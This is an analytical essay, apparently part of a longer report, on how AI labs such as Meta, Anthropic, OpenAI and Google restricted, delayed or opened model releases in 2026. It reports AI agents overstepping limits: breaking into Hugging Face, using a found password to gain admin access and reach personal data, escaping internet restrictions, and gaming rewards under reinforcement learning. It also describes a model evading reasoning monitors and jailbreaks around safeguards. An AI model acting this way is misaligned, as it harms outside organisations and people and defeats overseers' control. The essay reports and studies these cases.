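The two public benefit corporations, Anthropic and OpenAI, lead the *AI Safety Index*, but this is partly circular as evidence that legal form matters, because one governance indicator grades "Company Structure & Mandate" and can credit a company directly for its legal form. Averaging the letter grades for the five areas other than governance gives Anthropic about 2.5, OpenAI 2.1, Google DeepMind 2.0 and Meta 1.0. The order stays the same, but OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind nearly disappears.

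Companies with similar legal forms also get very different scores. Google DeepMind is 0.69 points ahead of Meta and more than a point ahead of Alibaba Cloud, but only 0.27 behind OpenAI. The top three also had the most capable models and the longest records of safety research. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, during its first months as a public benefit corporation. People might have expected the new legal form to raise the grade, though a small change in one panel's grades proves little.

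The transparency scores are even less related to legal form. Google scored higher than OpenAI. IBM, an ordinary listed company, came first with 95, followed by two venture-backed companies, Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to businesses, which often want documentation before they buy, and none had a model near the frontier whose details rivals would want to copy.

Neither ranking measures release caution. None of the 37 indicators in the *AI Safety Index* records whether a company delayed a model or limited access to it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform. Companies earn credit in the index for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a public statement on superintelligence. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, either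 because more careful companies are more willing to answer or because answering raised their scores.

Transparency scores do not necessarily reflect caution. A lab could release a dangerous model to everyone and still score well if it described the dangers in full. Anthropic held back its first Claude in 2022 without announcing it at the time, so the decision would not have raised its score on an index of published documents.

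## 2025 to 2026: Meta closes its best models and reopens others

Meta released Muse Spark, its first closed flagship model, on 8 April 2026. Meta had let people download the later Llama models, but it offered Muse Spark through the Meta AI app and its website without releasing the weights. By mid-October the company had published the weights of two other Muse models and launched a stronger one that it offered only as a hosted service. Mark Zuckerberg held a majority of Meta's shareholder votes throughout this period.

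Zuckerberg had left room for both open and closed releases. Nolan reports that in 2024, the same year he published his essay in favour of open source, he said on a podcast that a significant change in what AI could do might make open release unsafe. He gave a similar reason for caution in July 2025, saying that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns". When Muse Spark launched as a closed model, he said the Muse family would also include open ones, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

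### What Meta's biological tests found

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Bloomberg that Muse Spark had "triggered some high-risk areas in the course of early training", particularly in biology. According to Mint's report on the interview, he also argued that Meta can protect a model inside its own products in ways it could not once the weights were public.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, supports him on the danger. Meta rates a model "high risk" if releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophic attack. It considered, for example, whether a small group with little or moderate skill could carry out complex laboratory work, and whether well-funded experts could scale up production of a dangerous agent. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark without safeguards would help with at least one such plan, so it rated the model high risk.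 Safeguards lowered the rating to "moderate or lower", which Meta's rules require for release.

That second rating covers only the hosted model. Meta assumed that users would not have the weights, so it did not test malicious fine-tuning, which OpenAI had used on gpt-oss to see how dangerous an attacker could make that model. The report therefore can't show how risky Muse Spark would have been if Meta had released its weights.

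Wang's argument for hosting is sound on the model's safeguards, some of which would have survived a download better than others. Meta had filtered the training data, and a downloaded copy would still lack what the filtering had kept the model from learning. Meta had also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but outsiders had removed such training from Llama 2 for less than $200. The filters around the model and the monitoring of suspicious users run on Meta's servers, so a downloaded copy would have neither.

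Some of Meta's results weaken the case for keeping Muse Spark closed. Meta compared it with three unnamed open models on the practical steps of obtaining, making and delivering chemical and biological weapons. The strongest open model scored lower than Muse Spark on chemical threats (53.3 against 66.7), higher on biological threats (56.3 against 50.0) and the same on carrying out an operation (92.0). By Meta's measure, people could already download a model with roughly the same dangerous abilities. OpenAI had counted a similar finding in favour of publishing gpt-oss. The other two open models scored much lower, though, so such abilities were not yet common.

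Meta also reported that Muse Spark refused 98.0% of dangerous requests on one biology test, compared with 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But Meta tested its own complete product and tested GPT-5.4 through an API, without any extra safeguards in ChatGPT. The 98.0% result is also weak evidence of how often a downloaded copy would refuse.

### Llama 4, an expensive team and the wish to sell access

Outside accounts put more weight on Meta's business. Reuters wrote that the poor reception of Llama 4 had forced a change of strategy. Two months after that release, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a data company, in a deal that gave it about half of the business and brought over Wang and his senior engineers. Mint reports that Wang and his colleague Nat Friedman are under pressure to earn substantial revenue from Muse Spark, and that Meta is testing a chatbot subscription at $7.99 a month.

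But Meta hardly sold access to Muse Spark at first. Fortune (2026) called it "primarily an in-house tool", which few people could use outside Meta's own products. Advertising brought in 97.6% of Meta's revenue in 2025, so Zuckerberg's old argument that giving models away did not undercut the company's income was still true. Keeping Muse Spark closed protected revenue that Meta hoped to earn later. In July, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers through an API, and Zuckerberg promoted its "very low cost" (Fortune, 2026). Meta gave that version the same two risk ratings, high before safeguards and moderate or lower after them.

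Meta probably had reasons besides the biological tests for keeping Muse Spark closed, because it had started moving away from open release earlier. Zuckerberg gave his warning more than eight months before the launch, and executives had already discussed investing less in Llama.

Even so, Meta's scores make Wang's explanation more believable. On a test of practical virology, Muse Spark scored 49.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 49.5. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Muse Spark scored 65.4, while Anthropic had reported 93.0 for Claude Opus 4.6 on almost the same set. Muse Spark was therefore about as strong as a leading rival in the field Wang had named, though well behind in others. The April launch counts as release caution because Meta gave narrower access than it had to Llama and cited a safety reason, but its motives were mixed.

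### What had changed by October

On 10 August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that runs on a personal computer. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, which means the smaller model learned from the larger one. The company also promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, followed more than nine weeks later, on 15 October. It is probably version 1.2, because that number appears in the artwork's file name in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

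In that announcement, Meta mentioned one safety change to the model, "additional safety post-training", which it made because open weights carry their own risks. Meta also said that the model met the release thresholds of a newer safety framework. It released the weights before the full evaluation report, which it promised soon, and referred readers to a model card for detailed results.

Attackers could undo this training too. Meta didn't say in the announcement whether it had tried to undo the training itself, or whether the model would count as high risk without it. Muse Spark Open came from a later version than the one Wang had described as risky, so it probably contained at least as much knowledge of biology, unless Meta had deliberately removed some.

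Meta's leaders may also have become more willing to accept the risk. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published with Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg asked for humility about biological dangers. He pointed out that people had been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this had rarely become a significant problem. He wanted governments to control physical materials and approve cures faster. If harmful cases began to appear, he wrote, "we should adjust our strategy". That could work for a hosted model, but not for weights Meta has already published.

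Chinese labs had also published strong new models since April, so one more open model added less to what attackers could download, and Meta had more reason to compete for developers. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

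Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, linked the release to the European Union's AI Act, which exempts some open-source models from documentation rules. This explanation is weaker because the exemption covers only truly open-source models that pose no systemic risk, and Muse Spark Open's licence limits commercial use.

### Whether Meta opens what trails

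On 12 October, three days before it released Muse Spark Open, Meta launched two closed models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and sold access to them through its API and coding product. As with Muse Spark, Meta could not rule out that Wonder would be high risk for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*.

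| Release in 2026 | Access | Position at the time | Who made the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, April | Hosted, mostly in Meta's own apps | Fourth overall, weak at coding | Artificial Analysis for the rank; Meta also accepts that it trailed in coding |
| Muse Spark 1.1, July | Hosted, with an API | Behind the best Anthropic and OpenAI models on a coding test | An outside leaderboard |
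| Muse Glimmer, August | Open weights, Apache 2.0 licence | Among the best models of its size | Meta |
| Muse Wonder, October | Hosted, with an API | Level with the best versions of ChatGPT and Claude | Meta |
| Muse Spark Open, October | Open weights, Meta's own licence | Best American open model, level with leading Chinese ones | Meta |

Both open models were weaker than a model Meta kept closed, as the economics of open weights would predict. But Meta also closed a model that trailed the leaders. *Life After Llama* reports that Muse Spark ranked fourth at launch, and Mint relays a Financial Times report that Meta's employees preferred Claude for writing software. Whether Meta released a model openly depended more on whether it was Meta's best than on how it compared with rivals' models.

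The August promise would have broken this pattern, because Muse Spark 1.2 was then Meta's most advanced model on the market. But by the time Meta released the weights, it had launched Muse Spark 1.3 and Wonder. In October Wang said that Meta generally keeps its best model closed. Kitson, citing Bloomberg, reports that Wang's reasons were security and performance.

The table's last three positions depend on Meta's own claims, which need outside confirmation because its Llama 4 scores were misleading. According to ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026), Meta said Muse Spark Open matched and sometimes beat leading Chinese models. A month later, Chinese developers still held all the top places in Artificial Analysis' ranking of large open models. Muse Wonder may likewise be further behind its rivals than Meta says, but Meta evidently thought customers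 would pay for it.

### The delay Zuckerberg described in September

On 15 September, three days after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development of the most advanced AI, Zuckerberg wrote on X that Meta had "delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking its competitors to do the same (NDTV Profit, *Meta's Zuckerberg Favors Evaluators Over Slowdown Of AI Development*). He argued that each lab was responsible for its own pace. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he also expected the legal and financial consequences of causing harm to make companies careful.

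If Meta did hold back a finished model for months, that would be good evidence against the view that labs behind the leaders always hurry. The delay would also have been a significant loss by Zuckerberg's own reckoning, since he had written in August that even a two-month lead was "incredibly valuable".

But it isn't clear what Meta delayed. Muse is the name of both a family of models and Meta's AI agent, and news reports differ on which one Zuckerberg meant. He didn't give the original launch date or say what problem Meta had fixed. If he meant Muse Spark, Meta also had ordinary reasons to keep working on it, because it was weak at coding. The safety report does describe one precaution, giving early versions to a small share of users before the general launch. Zuckerberg made his claim afterward, during a public argument over who was being responsible, so it is weaker evidence than a delay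 that a lab announces and explains at the time.

### Independent directors under a controlling shareholder

In his August essay, Zuckerberg also wrote that it was in nobody's interest for him or anyone else to be the "sole decision-maker" on how companies deploy superintelligence. He said Meta was therefore "implementing" a structure that would give what he called its independent board of directors new powers to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release met them.

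This would add to Meta's earlier procedure. For Muse Spark, the key decision-makers on risk were Wang, the chief AI officer, and the director of alignment and risk, who consulted the legal, policy and compliance teams. Wang was therefore helping to judge whether his own division's model was safe enough.

Zuckerberg didn't say whether the review he proposed would happen before a release, or whether the directors could stop a model that failed it. He also didn't say whether they could stop one that met the criteria but still worried them, as OpenAI's safety committee can, or whether open weights would need stricter criteria than a hosted model. He sits on Meta's board, so it matters whether the power belongs to the whole board or only to its independent members. Reuters understood him to mean the independent directors.

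It is also uncertain how far Meta has carried out the plan. In September Wang wrote that every lab should have independent oversight of its safety criteria for launches, according to Asianet Newsable's *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*. Meta's October announcement of Muse Spark Open mentions the framework's thresholds but not whether directors had approved them or reviewed the release.

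Critics of the essay mostly objected to its larger argument, that spreading powerful AI widely would keep people safe. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute pointed to recent cases in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important, but thought only Meta would benefit if everybody used Meta's systems, even open ones.

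Austin (2026), a former vice president of civil rights at Meta, wondered which version of Zuckerberg had written the essay, recalling that Zuckerberg had once invested in teams devoted to responsible technology. Meta had cut about 8,000 jobs in May, including some in trust and safety.

In the essay, Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta was founder-controlled but said the chief executives of all the leading labs had extensive authority over releases. That is broadly true, but he can also replace the directors who are supposed to check him. Since Meta's board could already stop a release, the proposal mainly gives it a regular duty to review models. Voting out directors who refused to approve a model would take time and attract attention, which might make him wait or negotiate but would not stop him if he were determined to go ahead.

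In October Zuckerberg used his votes to change Meta's charter. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) reports that holding companies with about 56.1% of the votes approved the change in writing, so Meta needed no other shareholder's consent. A special committee of independent directors had unanimously recommended the change. The new charter, due to take effect in January 2027, creates non-voting shares, which Meta can use to raise money and pay employees without diluting Zuckerberg's control.

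## April to September 2026: the leading labs restrict their strongest models

On 7 April 2026, the day before Meta launched Muse Spark, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organisations. In September, OpenAI and Google also limited access to their strongest models. All three companies said their main reason was that their models had become very good at finding security flaws in software, which helps both people who want to repair the flaws and those who want to break in.

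### Access for defenders first

Anthropic set up a programme to give organisations that run important software a head start over attackers. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers don't know about. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was admitting about 150 more organisations. These are Anthropic's own figures, and a severity rating doesn't show how easily an attacker could have used a flaw.

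In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, the highest in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find zero-days in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first OpenAI model to do so.

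Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model's training data included some of the answers, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) that it discovered during the test. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox, which is meant to contain attacks, and gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary account.

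OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. On 3 September it gave the model to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT and API customers "in the coming days", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced hacking work. OpenAI planned to give more defenders this access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

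Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, and Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) described it as "rolling out soon". Four weeks earlier, the company had started Fairwind, a restricted programme for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technology companies, which had more than 650 partners according to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026). Some of these partners got Argon first. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reported that they and Google's own staff also got a version without the usual limits on hacking. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks applicants' backgrounds, lets only their security teams use the models and forbids sharing or reselling access.

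Google made a weaker claim about danger than OpenAI did. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, says the company could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was "approaching" the level at which it would significantly help people carry out high-impact cyberattacks. The report says the same about a threshold for biological information.

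| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form of the lab | Public benefit corporation with a trust | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | Subsidiary of a listed company |
| Start of access | 7 April | 3 September | 30 September |
| First users | About 50 organisations | Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme | Some of the Fairwind partners |
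| What other customers could not use | The whole model | Advanced hacking functions | The whole model at first; later, the version without limits on hacking |
| Wider access | None; Fable 5, with more safeguards, followed after nine weeks | Paying customers within days | Paying customers next, with no date |
| The lab's view of the hacking risk | Thousands of zero-days already found | Meets the highest threshold | Cannot rule out that it is approaching a threshold |

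All three labs released their models cautiously, but how strictly they limited access didn't match how dangerous they said the models were. OpenAI was the most certain that its model was dangerous, yet it gave ordinary customers access soonest. This is partly because the companies announced their models at different stages of safety work. OpenAI had finished most of its extra safety work on Astra by launch, while Google was still adjusting Argon's safeguards.

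Most of the evidence came from companies judging their own models. UK AISI provided some independent support, finding that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were much better at hacking than earlier models and that open models trailed them. The restrictions therefore withheld capabilities that attackers could not get by downloading an open model.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Labs can't easily remove hacking ability from a model without making it worse at programming. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was good at security because it was good at understanding and changing complex software. So the company trained one model and offered it in two versions. Anyone can buy Claude Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit its work in dangerous areas. Claude Mythos has fewer of these safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it.

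Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, which describes version 5.1, the system declines Fable customers' high-risk requests about hacking or the life sciences, or passes them to one of Anthropic's Opus models. A customer who wants help with a spreadsheet should notice no difference between Fable and Mythos. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the safeguards made little difference there.

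OpenAI did something similar without giving the versions separate names. Astra refuses dangerous hacking requests from ordinary users and a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky, while testers and Daybreak Blue members can do more with it. Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes the same pattern at Google, which had offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of a smaller Gemini model before it announced Argon.

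This method lets a lab sell a dangerous model widely without giving everyone access to its dangerous skills. But those skills are still in the version that everyone uses, so an outsider who finds a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) can reach them. OpenAI tested its models with hacking requests designed to get past refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate filters and user monitoring to catch the rest.

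OpenAI also monitors actions the model takes on its own initiative. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test. OpenAI later built a simulation from the hardest tasks in that test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read. Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because it was less likely than Sol to break security rules overall.

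### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a US export control directive ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company statement that Willison (2026) quotes in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. *Fable's Return and Fallout* identifies the Department of Commerce as the sender. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept its other models available.

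Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the national security concern. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order forced Anthropic to pull it* relays a report by the news site 9to5Mac that the government believed it had a method of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. If that is right, officials were responding to the main weakness of selling one model in two versions. The account is second-hand, though, and doesn't show how much dangerous help someone could get from the model using the method.

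Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with new safeguards and changes to access. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counted the suspension as 19 days. With government approval, Anthropic also restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a "fragile truce". The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, saw the directive as an escalation in the government's use of export controls on AI.

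Anthropic had already decided that Fable 5 was safe enough to sell, so the suspension doesn't count as caution on its part. The government also used a different test from Anthropic's. Anthropic considered whether an organisation defended important systems, and ten days before the directive it had extended Glasswing to more than fifteen countries. The government considered only whether a person was a foreign national, so a German hospital's security team could pass Anthropic's test and fail the government's.

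Google took part with Argon in a US process that gives the government access to new models before release. The process is voluntary, Help Net Security notes, so Google did not have to hold the model back or wait for approval. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reported that Google would still finish testing with US agencies and trusted partners before the wider release. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes OpenAI's own voluntary agreements with the American and British testing bodies. After June, labs had a stronger reason to volunteer, because officials had shown that they could take a model off the market the same day.

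### Publicity, chips and large customers

A company that withholds a model because it is too powerful also advertises the model's power, as critics of GPT-2 complained in 2019. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for the leading labs, gave this complaint some support when it wrote that recent models did not represent a sudden jump. In early 2025, researchers had forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would reach 87% in early 2026. The leading models scored about 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos, which the Forum considered only slightly above the trend.

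However, a steady trend can still carry a model past a dangerous level, and SWE-bench measures software repair rather than hacking. AISI did see a jump in hacking ability. Simon Willison, an independent software developer with no stake in Anthropic's publicity, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". The safeguards are also more disruptive than a publicity campaign would require. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, which is unlikely to impress paying customers.

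Limited computing power explains the restrictions in April better than those in later months. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times the later price of Fable 5, so it may have been too expensive to run for millions of people. But Anthropic promised its partners and other participants up to $100 million in credits, enough to buy 800 billion output tokens at full price. It therefore had considerable spare capacity, though far less than a public launch might have needed.

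By September the chip shortage can't have been the main reason for keeping Mythos restricted. Fable 5.1 was on general sale, and it is the same model as Mythos 5.1, so it needs roughly the same computing power. A shortage would also give a lab reason to limit overall use, but not to block hacking requests specifically. Google planned to launch Argon at half the normal price, $2 and $10 per million tokens, and a company that could not meet demand would be unlikely to start with a discount. Chip supply may still have affected the timing, since Sundar Pichai had said in July that Google put frontier model development first when allocating its own chips (9to5Google, 2026).

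The programmes also suited the labs' commercial interests. Glasswing's partners included some of the world's largest technology companies, among them the three cloud companies that resell Claude. Organisations that wanted to join Fairwind had to contact their Google Cloud account team, and Google directed those that weren't yet customers to sign up. After the defenders, Google based the next stage of access on payment rather than trust, admitting paid API customers and people with its $200-a-month subscription.

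Commercial interest helps explain which defenders got access first and who followed them, but not why the labs singled out hacking. A lab that mainly wanted to please large customers could have let them use the model for all their work, but Google limited Fairwind members to defensive and research work by their security teams. Anthropic's partners included the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit, and Anthropic gave $4 million to organisations that secure open-source software.

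### Danger, a lead or pressure

Two public benefit corporations and a listed company's subsidiary restricted their strongest models within six months, so the difference in legal form can't explain what they did. OpenAI's directors have the stricter duty on safety questions, but Anthropic kept its model from ordinary customers for longer, which is, if anything, the opposite of what one would expect from the written rules. OpenAI justified the release by the strength of Astra's safeguards and did not invoke the exception for rivals it wrote into its framework in 2025.

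A shared lead doesn't explain these restrictions well either. Anthropic was probably ahead when it restricted Mythos Preview. Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* that Astra seemed to beat Fable on most of the tests OpenAI reported, so OpenAI had at least caught up by September. Google had a much weaker claim to the lead. Pichai had admitted in July that its models needed to improve at coding, and Google's employees doubted Argon's coding abilities, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Inc. Russia. Zvi considered Argon a substantial advance for Google but wasn't tempted to use it instead of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

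In 2023 Google was behind and launched Bard over its reviewers' objections. In 2026 it was again trying to catch up, under the same share structure and chief executive, but it gave defenders access to Argon first. Argon was far more dangerous than Bard, and the government was watching more closely. Google also had less to lose by waiting, since its customers could already use other Gemini models. Argon may not have been ready either, and a restricted launch let Google show a flagship model while still working on it.

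The dangers common to the labs' models best explain what the labs restricted. All three restricted hacking, and Anthropic and Google also strengthened safeguards against biological misuse, but the labs left most other work alone. These dangers do not explain as well when the labs imposed restrictions or how long they kept them. AISI had mentioned GPT-5.5 together with Mythos, yet OpenAI rated no model before Astra above High, so Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have set different thresholds. Anthropic released a version for everyone nine weeks after Mythos Preview, while OpenAI held Astra back for several weeks. OpenAI's wait may have been shorter because Astra was competing with Fable, which was already on sale at the same price, or because OpenAI by then had months of practice with safeguards against hacking.

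Government pressure can't explain the start of the pattern, because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview two months before the directive and had put Fable 5 on sale with its safeguards before officials objected. The pressure may have contributed to what OpenAI and Google did in September. But Anthropic, which the government had punished, put Fable 5.1 on general sale on 1 September, so the punishment did not stop it from releasing models publicly. OpenAI also had another concern, the break-in at Hugging Face, which it gave as a reason for stronger safeguards.

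The labs may also have acted alike because they had discussed the problem beforehand. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published in February, two months before Mythos Preview, described an emerging consensus among its member companies on which hacking abilities should trigger stronger protection. Google was one of Anthropic's launch partners in April, so it could observe a restricted release as a participant before it designed Fairwind. Once Anthropic had shown that a lab could keep the dangerous functions for vetted users and still sell the rest, its rivals could do the same and lose much less business than by withholding a whole model.

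## September to December 2026: shelved releases and delayed training

On Monday 28 September 2026, OpenAI called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update of GPT-6 Astra. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* cites the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times as reporting that the reason was safety. Google gave up on Gemini 3.5 Pro that autumn, and in November Anthropic listed its shares and then announced that it had put off training its next model. The labs stopped at different stages of a model's development and for different reasons, although the headlines made their decisions sound alike.

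### OpenAI and Google drop planned models

In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. The company's head of safety systems linked the problem to the model's greater persistence. Persistence is useful because the model tries another approach when its first one fails, but that approach may be unauthorised. Anthropic disclosed a case of this in the prospectus for its share sale. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, an early version of one of its models kept working on an impossible test task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. It then changed settings there and accessed somebody's personal data.

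OpenAI's decision is a clear case of release caution because the company had a launch date, missed it and gave a safety reason at the time. It is unclear whether the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, was involved. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI later unveiled another Astra model, so the company dropped one version but continued the product line.

A few days before it shelved the model, OpenAI announced a pause in training. It reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got round the restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools until it was confident in additional safeguards.

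The two leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already paused some training in the summer. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares the two pauses. OpenAI paused for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic paused for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Both companies partly blamed their reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and can teach it to cheat or do damage to get the reward. The danger of the models explains these pauses better than the labs' legal form does, because each lab paused after its own models had misbehaved, and OpenAI paused again when its models misbehaved again.

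Engineers had blamed Gemini 3.5 Pro's missed deadlines on Google's neglect of coding, which is a complaint about quality. Google is not known to have given a safety reason for dropping the model, so the decision does not count as caution. Google did not slow down afterwards either. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents, the area where the engineers had said Google was weak.

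### What Anthropic delayed and what it released

On 30 November Dario Amodei published the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In its main paragraph, which StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he wrote that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Pretraining is the first stage of training, before a lab teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic wanted time to protect the weights against theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions and values. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said the company would extend the delay if progress by January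 was not good enough.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes this as a pause in the model's release, but the paragraph on the six weeks only concerns training. Anthropic was also holding back some releases for another reason. A CNN report carried by Scripps News says the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical reading of the essay, says Anthropic is holding back some newer models until its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, improve.

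| Anthropic's decision | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Released on 22 September |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Released on 9 November |
| General release of some newer models | On hold until misuse detection improves |
| Pretraining of the next model | Moved from November to January or later |
| Use of a new frontier model to develop more capable ones | Barred for 14 days after training, as an experiment |

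The hold seems best read as applying only to later models, in which case the releases of 9 November don't contradict it. Anthropic had answered a similar objection in September, when it released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down in his first essay. It said its call was largely about models that could fully automate AI research. It expected labs to be able to train such models soon, and said existing safeguards would be inadequate for them.

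The hold on general release counts as caution, but the six-week delay is cautious only if it makes the next model come out later. Nobody can tell yet, because Anthropic could make up the time in later stages of training. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause.

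Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. But the blog also gives the best reason to believe in the delay: Anthropic had disclosed it in the prospectus on 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. The company has also reassigned many staff, which is more expensive and harder to fake than changing a date. Nolan reports that dozens of technical staff had gone to work indefinitely on alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others were following, including senior leaders from the teams that build the models.

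Anthropic had waited longer before. In October Amodei wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He still called the six-week wait very substantial, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

### What the prospectus told investors

According to NDTV's summary, the account investors read in October said Anthropic had delayed pretraining for more than a month to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft. The summary doesn't mention improving alignment, the second of the two main reasons in the essay. Protecting the weights is a safety measure, since a thief could run the model without any safeguards, but it also protects the company's most valuable property, so even shareholders with no interest in safety could approve of it.

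Anthropic warned in its prospectus that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Dagens PS, drawing on Reuters' reading of an earlier draft, reports that new models drive customers' use of Claude and therefore revenue. Two customers had provided almost a quarter of revenue the year before, and many of the largest had no long-term contract and could leave. A company in that position is under pressure to keep releasing models, whoever owns its shares.

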